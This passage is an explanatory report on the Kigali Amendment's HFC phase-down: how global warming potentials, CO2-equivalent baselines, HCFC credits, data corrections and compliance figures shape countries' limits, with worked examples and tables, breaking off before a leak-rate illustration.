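The parties wrote the IPCC's 2007 values into the treaty, although the IPCC had published a newer set in 2013. OzonAction describes the treaty's numbers as standard "reporting values". The parties agreed on them as a common measure and need them to stay fixed. A party's limit is a percentage of its past consumption, so it must weight past and present consumption in the same way. Companies also need to know how their government will count a refrigerant when they choose one for equipment that will run for fifteen or twenty years. The parties probably chose the 2007 set for convenience, since European Union (EU) law already used it.

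The hundred-year horizon is a convention as well. HFC-32 breaks down within years, while much of the CO2 released stays in the air for centuries, so HFC-32 would have a higher GWP over a shorter period.

A fixed GWP can make the science look more exact than it is. *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, by Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, is part of the 2022 scientific assessment, which panels prepare for the parties every four years. It puts the uncertainty in the radiative forcing of these gases (the extra heat they trap) at about 14 per cent for gases that last more than roughly five years and 24 per cent for shorter-lived ones. GWPs are less certain still, because they also depend on estimates of how long the gas lasts and of the warming from CO2. The European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC), a trade body for producers of these gases, puts the uncertainty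 in GWPs at 30 to 50 per cent.

New estimates come from two directions, and the difference matters for the limits. GWP is a fraction:

**GWP of a gas = warming from 1 kg of the gas ÷ warming from 1 kg of CO2**

Better measurements of how HFC-125 absorbs infrared light, or how fast it breaks down, change the top of the fraction for HFC-125 only. A new estimate for CO2 changes the bottom, which is the same for every gas, so all GWPs move by the same percentage. According to EFCTC's *IPCC AR6 updated GWP values for HFCs and HFOs* (2021), revised figures for CO2 alone raised the GWPs in one 2020 study by about 14 per cent.

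### What happens to a limit when GWPs change

Write *t* for the tonnes of a gas that a party consumes this year, *b* for its tonnes of that gas in the baseline years, *g* for the gas's GWP, and *p* for the percentage in force. Leaving the HCFC component aside, the party complies if:

**Σ (t × g) ≤ p × Σ (b × g)**

Now multiply every GWP by the same number, *k*:

**k × Σ (t × g) ≤ p × k × Σ (b × g)**

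The factor *k* appears on both sides and cancels. If all GWPs rise by 10 per cent, the party's level and its limit both rise by 10 per cent, so it may use the same amounts of the same gases as before. A new weight also cancelled out for methyl bromide, which was the only gas in its group. Here, the change cancels only if every gas's GWP changes by the same proportion.

When only some values change, nothing cancels. Suppose a country's baseline is 1,000 tonnes of R-410A and it now uses 1,000 tonnes of HFC-32:

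| GWPs used | Baseline (tonnes of CO2e) | Current level (tonnes of CO2e) | Current level as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty values | 2,087,500 | 675,000 | 32.3% |
| Both gases 10% higher | 2,296,250 | 742,500 | 32.3% |
| Only HFC-125 10% higher | 2,262,500 | 675,000 | 29.8% |
| Only HFC-32 10% higher | 2,121,250 | 742,500 | 35.0% |

From 2029, most developed countries face a limit of 30 per cent of their baseline. This country would exceed that limit under the treaty's GWP values. If the parties raised the GWP of HFC-125 alone, the country would comply without changing any air conditioners, because its past use of the gas would count for more and raise its baseline. Revising relative GWPs therefore makes compliance easier for countries that have already moved away from the gases whose GWPs rise, and harder for countries that moved to them.

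The cancellation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the parties recalculate baselines with the new GWPs. The amendment's wording supports this, since it defines a baseline as an average of calculated levels, not as a fixed number of tonnes of CO2e. If a party's baseline used the old values while its current level used the new ones, a uniform 10 per cent rise in GWPs would tighten its limit by about 9 per cent. The second is that HCFC values rise along with HFC values. In a baseline that is half HFCs and half HCFC component, a 10 per cent rise in HFC values alone raises the baseline by only 5 per cent, which makes the limit about 4.5 per cent stricter.

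The available estimate for a real market comes from EFCTC, which compared total HFC supply in the EU under different sets of GWP values. With the values from the IPCC's 2021 report, supply in CO2e was 11 to 13 per cent higher for each year from 2007 to 2017, and 9 per cent higher for 2018 and 2019. The increase was smaller in the later years mainly because companies had cut supply of HFC-143a much more than supply of other HFCs. EFCTC's *Refrigerant GWP values* repeats the comparison with the 2020 study's values and finds increases of 17 to 19 per cent up to 2017 and 14 to 15 per cent afterwards.

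Most of each increase is therefore uniform and cancels out. The remaining gap, between 9 per cent and 11 to 13 per cent, means that EU supply in 2018 and 2019 was about 2 to 4 per cent smaller relative to earlier years when measured with the newer values than with the 2007 values. EFCTC concludes that an update would have very little overall effect and would cause confusion between EU and treaty reporting. Its members sell these gases, so it has an interest in keeping the current values, but the algebra supports its conclusion that the effect would be small for the EU's phase-down. The change could be bigger for a country that had dropped or adopted one gas on a large scale.

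The argument is weaker for rules that use an absolute cut-off. EIA notes that regulators and others often treat a refrigerant as climate-friendly if its GWP is below 150. HFC-152a, which the treaty lists at 124, would fail that test if its GWP rose by more than 21 per cent, and no baseline would rise with it to compensate. EFCTC answers that legislators chose such thresholds with the available refrigerants in mind, knowing how uncertain the GWPs were, so new estimates don't undermine them. This is a fair defence of keeping old values with old thresholds, but in making it EFCTC concedes that the threshold partly serves to approve particular products.

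### The power to revise

The amendment gave the parties a simple way to change the GWPs in the annexes. Under point (ii) of Article 2, paragraph 9(a), they may decide, "based on the assessments" of their scientific and technical panels, whether to adjust the GWPs and by how much. UNEP's text permits adjustments but does not require them, so a new IPCC report does not change the GWPs in the annexes until the parties act on it.

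No adjustment to these GWPs is known, nor any proposal for one. In May 2026 the GWPs in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*, the list of HCFCs, were still those of 2016. The parties have considered adjusting HFC baselines that the COVID-19 pandemic had lowered, according to a UN meeting report in the online archive ToxicDocs, but that proposal did not change the GWPs. ODPs can also be changed by adjustment, and there is one precedent. In 1995 the parties cut methyl bromide's ODP, which EFCTC overlooks when it claims that they have not changed any ODP since 1987.

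The parties came closest to revising a GWP in 2018, when they adopted the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/10* to fill gaps in the HCFC list. Only 8 of the 40 entries for HCFCs in Annex C have a GWP. A footnote gives the rest a default value of zero "until a GWP value is included" by adjustment. Some of the blanks were clearly layout mistakes. HCFC-123 has two entries, one for the whole family of isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) and one for the isomer that companies sell. The GWP of 77 was next to the entry for the family, and the entry for the commercial isomer was blank. HCFC-124 had the same problem.

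The parties instructed the Secretariat to calculate HFC baselines using the GWP of the commercial isomer for HCFC-123 and HCFC-124. For quantities that countries had reported simply as HCFC-141 or HCFC-142, it was to use the GWP of HCFC-141b or HCFC-142b, respectively. The instruction clarified what the parties had meant for HCFC-123 and HCFC-124, but it went further for HCFC-141 and HCFC-142, because Annex C contained no value for them and the footnote called for an adjustment. The parties used an ordinary decision instead, and both entries are still blank.

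These zeros have the opposite effect from the zero ODP of HFCs. HCFCs enter the CO2e account only as part of a baseline, so a GWP of zero reduces a country's allowance. A country that had reported 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-141 would have received no credit for it. At HCFC-141b's GWP of 725, the same quantity would count as 725,000 tonnes of CO2e, before applying the percentage in the amendment's baseline formula. Countries therefore had a strong reason to ask for this gap to be closed, which may be why the parties closed it so quickly.

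### HFCs outside the list

Another gap is that Annex F lists only 18 HFCs, whereas Burkholder and colleagues compiled data on 162, not counting HFOs. An HFC outside the annex is not a controlled substance, so any amount of it counts as zero.

In 2017 the parties noted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/12* that Annex F contains the HFCs then in commercial use and that HFCs not listed there had "minimal or no known production or consumption". They asked their panels to report every four years from 2023, for information only, on unlisted HFCs with a GWP at least as high as the lowest in Annex F, which is 53, for HFC-152.

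A few months before that decision, EIA had drawn attention to three unlisted gases with high GWPs: HFC-227ca (2,640), HFC-245cb (4,620) and HFC-329p (2,360). HFC-227ca is an isomer of HFC-227ea, which Annex F lists with a GWP of 3,220. A thousand tonnes of HFC-227ea therefore count as 3.22 million tonnes of CO2e, while the same amount of HFC-227ca counts as zero, even though it causes more than four-fifths as much warming. EIA argued that the limits on listed gases could create a market for unlisted ones. At the Kigali meeting, Switzerland and Norway had already proposed that the parties discourage companies from developing new HFCs with high GWPs.

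The fear is consistent with the treaty's history, in which limits on one family of gases created demand for the next. But a new refrigerant has to be safe, efficient and cheap to make, and a company that invested in HFC-227ca would know that the parties could add it to the list. EIA itself acknowledged that none of the three gases was in significant commercial use. For now, the gap is a potential problem that someone needs to monitor. Closing it would be slow, however, because adding a gas to the annex requires an amendment.

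The parties left out HFOs and HFC-161 for another reason, their low GWPs. HFOs are chemically HFCs too, but a double bond between two carbon atoms makes them break down quickly in the air. The North American proposals of 2010 to 2012 listed two of them, HFO-1234yf and HFO-1234ze, together with HFC-161. According to EIA, the 2013 version dropped all three without explanation, while the island states kept HFOs in their proposal.

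Omitting the three gases makes almost no difference to the total in CO2e. HFC-161 has a GWP of 12, so 1,000 tonnes of it would add 12,000 tonnes of CO2e, less than 2 per cent of what the same amount of HFC-32 adds. (The unit does not measure harms other than warming, such as those from the substances HFOs break down into.) EIA objected to the loss of information. Countries need not license or report a gas that is not in the annex, yet the three gases were components of 36 of the 40 HFC blends that the treaty's technical panel had identified. Without figures for them, customs officers have less to check declarations against, and a smuggler can label a controlled HFC as an HFO. Smugglers had already passed off CFCs as HCFCs, and HCFCs as HFCs. EIA has the stronger argument here, because the parties could have required reporting without setting any limit, with little burden on anyone who was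 declaring honestly.

### National law and the Paris Agreement

The main national laws use the treaty's numbers. In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 calls its weights "exchange values" and gives the same 18 HFCs the same figures as Annex F. It also covers their isomers, so it limits HFC-227ca, which the treaty does not limit.

The EU's 2014 F-gas Regulation, which predates the Kigali Amendment, used the IPCC's 2007 global warming potentials (GWPs), and its 2024 replacement keeps them for HFCs. The 2014 regulation let the European Commission update the GWPs in its annexes (EFCTC, *Learn About Selecting and Using GWP values for Refrigerants*, 2021), which is quicker than a vote of all the treaty's parties. But if the Commission updated the HFC values on its own, a company's EU figures would no longer match those its government sends to the Ozone Secretariat.

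Countries report emissions under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, using different values from the Kigali Amendment's. They use the IPCC's 2013 values, which are 677 for HFC-32 and 3,170 for HFC-125. A thousand tonnes of R-410A therefore count as 2,087,500 tonnes of CO2e when a country imports them under the Kigali Amendment, but as 1,923,500 tonnes, 8 per cent less, when they leak and are reported under the Paris Agreement. To compare a country's HFC consumption under the first treaty with its HFC emissions under the second, both figures must first be converted back to tonnes of gas.

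### Revising a weight and replacing the unit

Changing the GWP of HFC-125 is very different from introducing GWP in the first place, even though both put new numbers into an annex. Revising a weight puts a better estimate of the same property into the same formula. The parties did this with methyl bromide when they came to think that it destroyed less ozone than their first figure implied. Replacing the unit means measuring a different property, because the old one no longer reflects the harm that the rule is meant to limit.

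Asking whether perfect measurement would solve a problem can help show whether it calls for a corrected value or a different unit. If scientists knew exactly how much heat HFC-125 traps, the parties could correct its GWP and the limit would work better. But even if scientists had known everything about ozone chemistry in 2016, the ODP of HFC-134a would still have been zero and its warming would have gone uncounted.

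Revising a GWP is also legally easier than changing the unit. A revision takes one vote, binds all parties within months and leaves most percentage limits nearly where they were. Setting limits on HFCs in a new unit took seven years of negotiation, new baselines and ratification by each country that wished to be bound. However, an amendment can be required even when the unit stays the same, as it would be for adding HFC-227ca to Annex F.

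A move from hundred-year to twenty-year GWPs would be a borderline case. The parties might argue that their power to adjust GWPs covers it, since they would only be changing numbers in a column. But the column is headed "100-Year Global Warming Potential", and the new numbers would measure warming over twenty years. They would also change the weights of short-lived gases relative to long-lived ones, so the effect would not cancel out of the limits.

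## How the baselines were rebuilt in CO2 equivalents

The baseline from which a party's HFC limits are calculated has two parts, both in CO2e:

**HFC baseline = average HFC consumption in the baseline years + a share of the old HCFC baseline**

The part carried over from the old baseline is the HCFC component. Countries that make HFCs also have a production baseline, which uses production figures instead. The baseline years, the share and the limits differ among four groups of countries:

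| Parties | Baseline years for HFCs | Share of old HCFC baseline | First limit | Later limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most non-Article 5 parties | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Five other non-Article 5 parties | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% from 2020 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Article 5 parties, Group 1 | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
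| Article 5 parties, Group 2 | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

The five countries in the second row are Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, according to OzonAction. Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other developing countries are in Group 1. Developed countries make most of their cuts by 2029, whereas Group 2 may still use 70 per cent of its baseline in 2046 and must drop to 15 per cent in 2047.

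### Why the parties credited past HCFC use

OzonAction explains that the baselines include an HCFC component because countries phasing out HCFCs may replace some of them with HFCs. Without it, the countries that had moved to HFCs earliest would have received the largest baselines. A country that still ran its air conditioners on HCFC-22 in 2020 would have received a small one, just as it was about to need a substitute.

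The amendment gives no reason for the figures of 15, 25 and 65 per cent, but two of them match HCFC limits that applied during the baseline years. Developing countries could consume 65 per cent of their HCFC baselines from 2020 to 2022. The limit for developed countries was 25 per cent from 2011 to 2013, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2F*, and the five countries in the second row received that share. If the negotiators took the figures from these limits, they credited countries with the HCFCs they were allowed to use, whether or not they used them.

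Group 2's credit is also 65 per cent, but this does not match its HCFC limit, which fell to 32.5 per cent in 2025, the second of its three baseline years.

### Converting an old HCFC baseline

The old HCFC baselines are in ODP-tonnes, and an ODP-tonne has no fixed value in CO2e. To convert one, a party divides by the gas's ODP to get back to tonnes of gas, then multiplies by its GWP. For 100 ODP-tonnes of HCFC-22, the result is:

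**100 ÷ 0.055 = 1,818 tonnes of gas; 1,818 × 1,810 = 3.29 million tonnes of CO2e**

For 100 ODP-tonnes of HCFC-141b, it is:

**100 ÷ 0.11 = 909 tonnes of gas; 909 × 725 = 0.66 million tonnes of CO2e**

Two countries with identical records under the ozone limits can therefore have HCFC baselines that differ fivefold in CO2e. The conversion works only if a government knows which gases it used in the years used to set its old baseline, which for developing countries are 2009 and 2010.

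Reported figures show the same spread. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/9* gives Guinea's HCFC consumption for 2009, before a later correction, as 21.77 ODP-tonnes, or 716,543 tonnes of CO2e. That is about 32,900 tonnes of CO2e per ODP-tonne, the rate for pure HCFC-22. Bosnia and Herzegovina's rate is about 19,300, which suggests a mixture of gases.

Now suppose that a Group 1 country used an average of 600 tonnes of HFC-134a and 400 tonnes of R-410A a year from 2020 to 2022. Its HFC use comes to (600 × 1,430) + (400 × 2,087.5) = 1.69 million tonnes of CO2e. Adding 65 per cent of the old HCFC baseline gives 3.83 million tonnes if that baseline was 100 ODP-tonnes of HCFC-22, and 2.12 million if it was 100 ODP-tonnes of HCFC-141b. The limits then fall as follows:

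| From | Percentage of baseline | Limit with HCFC-22 history (million tonnes of CO2e) | Limit with HCFC-141b history (million tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% | 3.83 | 2.12 |
| 2029 | 90% | 3.45 | 1.91 |
| 2035 | 70% | 2.68 | 1.48 |
| 2040 | 50% | 1.92 | 1.06 |
| 2045 | 20% | 0.77 | 0.42 |

With the HCFC-22 history, the country could keep using 1.69 million tonnes a year until the end of 2044, but with the HCFC-141b history it would have to go below that level in 2035.

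The difference is partly justified because the first country has twice as much gas to replace. Its credit of 2.14 million tonnes of CO2e would cover almost 3,170 tonnes of HFC-32 but only about 1,025 tonnes of R-410A, well short of the 1,818 tonnes of HCFC-22 in its old baseline. The formula is the same whichever substitute a country chooses, so it is tight for a country that moves to R-410A and generous for one that moves to HFC-32.

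### The CFC share in developed countries' baselines

A developed country's HCFC baseline is its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The CFC share was 3.1 per cent until the parties lowered it by adjustment in 1995, as UNEP records. This share presumably gave countries room to replace CFCs with HCFCs, so the HCFC component in the Kigali Amendment's baselines repeats an older method.

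The amendment takes 15 or 25 per cent of this old baseline, "expressed in CO2 equivalents" in the Ozone Secretariat's text, so the CFCs needed GWPs.

US law applies the formula the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) says the national baselines take account of past amounts of HFCs, HCFCs and CFCs. According to AHRI (2023), a trade association for makers of heating and cooling equipment, the United States adds 15 per cent of its 1989 HCFCs and 0.42 per cent of its 1989 CFCs (15 per cent of 2.8 per cent) to its average HFC use. The resulting consumption baseline is 302.5 million tonnes of CO2e, according to *Phase Down the Production and Consumption of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a federal performance goal led by Betsy Shaw and Paul Gunning of the EPA.

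Giving CFCs their own GWPs makes the credit smaller. If a country consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1989, 2.8 per cent of that is 280 ODP-tonnes, or 3.05 million tonnes of CO2e at the GWP of CFC-12. The credit would be 9.21 million tonnes of CO2e if the country could count it as 280 ODP-tonnes of HCFC-22, the gas that the old rule would have let it use.

### Room above actual use

The size of the HCFC component determines whether the first cut requires a developing country to consume less HFC than it did in 2020–2022. In 2029 the limit for Group 1 falls to 90 per cent of the baseline. If the HCFC component makes up more than 10 per cent of a country's baseline, its average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 was less than 90 per cent of the baseline, and therefore below the new limit.

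Plans that countries have submitted to the Multilateral Fund fit this arithmetic. EIA (2025) and EIA (2026) review nineteen of them for Group 1 countries, including these nine:

| Country | HCFC component as a share of baseline | HFC use in 2024, compared with 2020–2022 average | Proposed HFC use in 2029, compared with 2020–2022 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 60% | +152% | +114% |
| Bhutan | 50% | −2% | +82% |
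| South Africa | 37% | +16% | +36% |
| Brazil | 27% | −18% | +23% |
| Thailand | 27% | −24% | +10% |
| Nigeria | 23% | +25% | +8% |
| Eritrea | 14% | +16% | +4% |
| Uganda | 8% | −2% | −2% |
| Serbia | 6% | −6% | −5% |

Botswana's plan would limit HFC use to 15 per cent below the baseline, which is stricter than the treaty requires but would still let use more than double. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 84 plans, and 69 of them allowed more HFC use in 2029 than the country's average in 2020–2022, according to EIA.

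EIA blames the 65 per cent share, which it says drastically overestimated growth in most countries. It calculates that developing countries' HCFC use in the Group 1 baseline years averaged only 41 per cent of their HCFC baselines. That average is inexact because fewer countries reported in the later years. It is the mean of 49 per cent for 2020, when all 147 countries reported, 35 per cent for 2021, when 126 did, and 39 per cent for 2022, when 125 did. The combined baseline of the reporting countries also drops by more than half after 2020, so at least one very large consumer, probably China, is missing from the later data. More complete data still support EIA's main point. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) puts developing countries' latest HCFC use at 35.9 per cent of the baseline, and even the 49 per cent for 2020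 is well below 65.

Yet a rise in HFC use does not necessarily mean more warming, since replacing HCFC-22 with the same amount of HFC-32 cuts the warming effect by 63 per cent. EIA accepts that some growth in HFCs was appropriate while countries phased out HCFCs, but it objects to growth beyond what the phase-out requires. A country's HFC total alone is not enough to work out how much of its growth is excess.

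The Fund's secretariat faced the same difficulty when it tried to estimate the climate benefit of the plans. If it compared the plans' targets with countries' most recent HFC use, almost all the plans would appear to harm the climate, according to a document that EIA quotes. It could instead compare the targets with a forecast of HFC use without any plan. EIA supports that in principle, but wants the forecast to start from the HCFCs that countries actually used, because a forecast based on the 65 per cent share would exaggerate the benefit.

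In 2024 Botswana, Angola and Eritrea each reported HFC use within 0.05 per cent of their baselines. Angola was 19 tonnes of CO2e below its limit of 3,878,000 tonnes. The most likely reason is that their governments issued import quotas up to the limit and importers filled them, although such close agreement is also a reason to check the data. Brazil and Thailand were 40 and 45 per cent below their baselines, which suggests that both could have accepted lower limits with little difficulty. A generous baseline therefore allows HFC use to grow but does not always cause it to.

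### Baseline years that lay in the future

When the parties adopted the amendment in October 2016, the baseline years for developed countries had already passed. Those for developing countries were four to ten years away, so governments and companies knew that higher consumption in those years would raise later limits.

An extra tonne of CO2e consumed in one baseline year raises the three-year average by a third of a tonne. For a Group 1 country, this adds a third of a tonne to the limit in each year from 2024 to 2028, 0.3 tonnes in each year from 2029 to 2034, and smaller amounts after that. By the end of 2044, the country may consume about 5.5 tonnes more than it otherwise could. The extra tonne does not have to be used in the baseline year, because the treaty measures consumption by imports and production, so an importer can stockpile gas in 2022 and sell it in 2023.

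Later baseline years also had advantages for developing countries, whose cooling markets were growing. Using 2011–2013 would have based their limits on a time when fewer people could afford air conditioning. Many countries lacked records for those years. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text, developing countries could wait until 2021 to license HFC imports and exports, so even some 2020 figures predated a licensing system.

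Two things weakened the incentive to inflate consumption. A company that bought surplus gas paid for it alone, while the higher limit belonged to the whole country, so this made sense mainly if the company expected its government to distribute quotas according to past sales. The Fund also had a cut-off date for industrial capacity, which OzonAction gives as 1 January 2020 for Group 1 and 1 January 2024 for Group 2. A manufacturer that built an HFC production line after that date could not expect the Fund to pay for converting it, but the cut-off did not stop the line's consumption from counting towards the baseline.

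HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, and then fell, according to the Ozone Secretariat's draft briefing note of July 2026. One would expect this timing if the incentive to raise baselines had worked. The note calls the fall a significant achievement because it came well ahead of any obligation, but does not consider whether that incentive had raised the peak.

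Brazil's corrected HFC consumption for 2022 is 79.4 million tonnes of CO2e. EIA gives the country's average for the three baseline years as 53.5 million, which implies that 2022 was about twice the average of 2020 and 2021. By 2024 consumption had fallen to 43.7 million. EIA also found unusually large increases during the baseline years in several of the countries whose plans it reviewed in 2025. Nigeria's corrected figures also rose, from 13.3 million tonnes in 2020 to 24.6 million in 2022, but they were still 24.0 million in 2024, which looks more like a growing market than a temporary surge.

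A surge in 2022 could be innocent, since importers may have been refilling their stocks after the pandemic depressed trade in 2020 and 2021. The fall after 2022 could reflect a move to gases with lower GWPs, which would reduce the total in CO2e without any fall in tonnage. HFC-32, one of the lower-GWP gases, was the HFC that developing countries consumed most by weight in 2024. If that move explains the fall, the average GWP of the gas consumed should have dropped. If importers were instead using up stocks they had built up, the average GWP should have changed little, and imports should recover once the stocks run out.

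China would be the best test, because it consumes more HFCs than any other developing country and also exports them. If its factories raised output in 2020–2022 to secure larger quotas, they should have produced more than customers at home and abroad were using, and stocks should have grown. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing note combines all Article 5 parties in one trend, so Chinese overproduction would look the same as growing demand elsewhere. The timing and the Brazilian figures justify suspicion, but they do not show that anyone deliberately inflated a baseline.

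### Pandemic relief and corrected data

Some countries had the opposite problem, a baseline that was too low, because the pandemic had reduced their HFC use in the years that would determine their limits for decades. The July 2023 agenda in the ToxicDocs archive included a proposal to adjust the affected baselines, but the parties agreed on a narrower remedy later that year.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16* covers eight countries: Botswana, Cuba, Mauritius, Moldova, Mongolia, Rwanda, Saint Lucia and Turkmenistan. Each had used less HFC in 2020–2022 than in 2018–2019, had written to the Secretariat about the effect of the pandemic, and expected to exceed its baseline in 2024. The parties left the baselines unchanged but agreed to wait until 2027, when data for 2026 will become available, before examining whether these countries were complying with their HFC consumption limits.

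The delay was a sensible response to a temporary shock. A higher baseline would have raised every limit for the eight countries, including the final one, and other countries would have asked for the same treatment. The delay gives the eight countries time to recover and then expires. It does not help a country whose normal demand is higher than its baseline. Such a country will face the same limit in 2027, with less time before the 2029 cut.

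The parties change baselines when the data behind them were wrong. A country must say which years need correcting, explain the error and supply evidence such as invoices, customs documents or surveys. The treaty's Implementation Committee reviews the request, and a meeting of all the parties decides. In 2024 the parties approved changes for El Salvador and Honduras, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/14*, and in 2025 they approved changes for eleven more countries.

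Nine of these thirteen baselines rose. Nigeria's average HFC use for 2020–2022 went from 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes of CO2e, which raised its baseline from about 15.2 million to 25.0 million. Without the correction, Nigeria's use in 2024 would have been 58 per cent above its limit instead of 4 per cent below. Morocco's average rose by 71 per cent, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that the new data confirmed the country's compliance.

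Correcting HCFC data can change a baseline as much as correcting HFC data, as it did in Guinea. The country revised its average HFC use up by a third, from 1.34 million to 1.78 million tonnes of CO2e. It also corrected its HCFC consumption from 21.77 ODP-tonnes to 1.03 for 2009, and from 23.45 to 0.75 for 2010, which cut its HCFC component from about 484,000 tonnes of CO2e to 19,000. Under the amendment's formula, the two corrections together lowered Guinea's baseline by 1.5 per cent.

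A government that has exceeded its limit has a strong reason to search for forgotten imports from the baseline years, since counting them would raise the limit, but one well below its limit gains nothing by finding that it overreported. Some countries have nevertheless asked for lower baselines. In 2026 Belize requested a cut of 67 per cent after finding that it had applied the wrong unit conversions. The committee accepted its invoices and import licences, and sent the request to the next meeting of the parties with a draft decision to approve it.

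The committee has been stricter when countries request increases without supporting documents. It has considered Armenia's request for a 56 per cent rise at five meetings and is now waiting for an independent check of the country's HFC consumption, due in 2027. Mali asked for a rise of 273.5 per cent after a survey found imports that its first report had missed. It notified the Secretariat of its HFC licensing system only in July 2024, after the baseline years, and the only evidence it could offer was signed declarations from importers, so the committee asked for more. Even the baseline Mali requested, about 1.49 million tonnes of CO2e, would be below the 1.77 million it reported for 2024.

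### Group 2's unfinished baselines

Group 2's baseline years end in December 2026. Until then, an extra tonne still raises later limits by a total of about 5.3 tonnes through 2046. The Ozone Secretariat expects to establish the group's baselines from 2027, once the countries have reported data for all three years.

The UAE reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes of CO2e for 2024, the first of these years. Among developing countries, only China reported more. According to EIA, the UAE's figure was over 20 per cent higher than those of India and Brazil combined, although its HCFC baseline was only the eighth largest in the developing world. EIA treats the figure as a sign of extraordinary growth, but it could also reflect stockpiling or a failure to record re-exports, since the UAE is a major trading hub. If the figure stands, that one year will add almost 50 million tonnes to the UAE's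 baseline, about two thirds of Brazil's entire baseline.

Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three members of the group, had not ratified the amendment by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. If they join later under the same terms, their baselines will also come from 2024–2026. The Ozone Secretariat noted in July 2026 that Saudi Arabia had ratified but missed its deadline for reporting baseline data.

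Consumption in 2027 will be a better test of the incentive to inflate baselines than the 2022 peak was. No global pandemic disrupted 2024–2026, and Group 1, whose baseline years have passed, can serve as a control. If Group 2's consumption falls sharply in 2027 and Group 1's does not, inflated baselines would be the most likely explanation.

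## Compliance and emissions since 2019, and the unexplained HFC-23

The amendment's limits began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024, with a freeze, for Group 1. Group 2 faces no limits until 2028. Nearly all the countries with limits have kept within them. The effect on the atmosphere is harder to establish, because HFCs leak from equipment for years after a country has counted them, and because far more HFC-23 is reaching the air than governments report.

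### Ratification and the first limits

By mid-November 2026, according to allAfrica, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, seven more than a year earlier. The 175 that had joined by October were home to over 92 per cent of the world's population, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the tenth anniversary. None of the countries still outside is a major producer of HFCs. They include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Myanmar, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have not joined either, although the negotiators gave them a gentler timetable than other developed countries got.

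By 31 October 2025, 194 parties had submitted their data for 2024, and only Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe had not, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). The count covers all the treaty's gases, so it includes countries that do not yet have to report HFCs.

In its July 2026 draft of the briefing note, the Ozone Secretariat found that all but one developed country had met its targets for 2019 and 2024. It did not name the exception. It also found that almost all Group 1 countries had met the 2024 freeze.

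EIA, by contrast, has counted 14 countries above their baselines. This is compatible with "almost all" of Group 1 being in compliance, since 14 countries would be about a tenth of the group. A country that exceeded its baseline before 2024 broke no limit, and a later correction to a baseline can bring a country under its limit, as Nigeria's did. The parties have also put off judging the eight countries with pandemic relief. A count of countries is also a poor guide to the world total, because it gives Saint Lucia the same weight as China.

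Group 1 countries seldom had difficulty meeting the freeze, because the HCFC component left so much room in their baselines. Their compliance so far shows that they can license and report HFC imports, which many could not do in 2016, but it does not show that they can reduce HFC consumption.

Limited funding may slow developing countries' move away from HFCs. In May 2026 the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between 1.28 and 1.76 billion US dollars for 2027 to 2029, including at least 702 million for HFC work, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). The Secretariat reports that the parties, meeting in Kigali in November, agreed on 695 million in total, including 335 million left over from earlier years. The shortfall should matter less for the undemanding 2029 limit than for the cuts in 2035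 and 2040, because the later factories convert, the more equipment there will be that needs HFCs for servicing.

All these figures depend on what governments record at the border. Smuggled gas does not appear in a country's reported consumption, so a country can report that it is within its limit while its market uses more. African countries proposed a study of tools against illegal trade and a checklist for licensing systems. Canada, Australia, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland made a similar proposal. The parties could not agree on a decision in November and will return to the subject in 2027.

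### The peak in production and consumption

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Production and consumption in developing countries peaked a year earlier, in 2022, because of growing markets, an incentive to raise their baselines, or both.

These dates imply that the developed countries' total rose in 2023, since the world total was higher than in 2022 while the developing countries' total was lower. The Secretariat does not discuss this rise. One plausible reason is that importers stocked up because they expected smaller quotas in 2024, when the developed countries' limit was due to drop from 90 to 60 per cent of the baseline. Another is that the set of reporting countries changed, as countries that ratified late, such as the United States in late 2022, began to submit annual data.

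If importers stocked up, actual use of HFCs fell less in 2024 than the official figures show. If new countries joined the count, the true world peak may have come in 2022. Data for 2025 and 2026 will help test both possibilities, because stocks run out and the list of reporting countries is now fairly stable. For now, the claim that HFC supply has peaked depends on one year of decline.

### Why emissions lag behind supply

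Almost all HFC emissions come from products already in use. Refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps produced 91 per cent of them in 2020, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and foams another 5.5 per cent. A limit on new supply affects the gas already in these products only gradually.

An example with round numbers shows how long the delay can be. Suppose that consumption of a gas grows by 10 per cent a year until it reaches 100 tonnes in 2023, then falls by 5 per cent a year. Suppose too that 13 per cent of the bank leaks each year, the rate that Velders and colleagues used for HFC-125 in their 2009 study:

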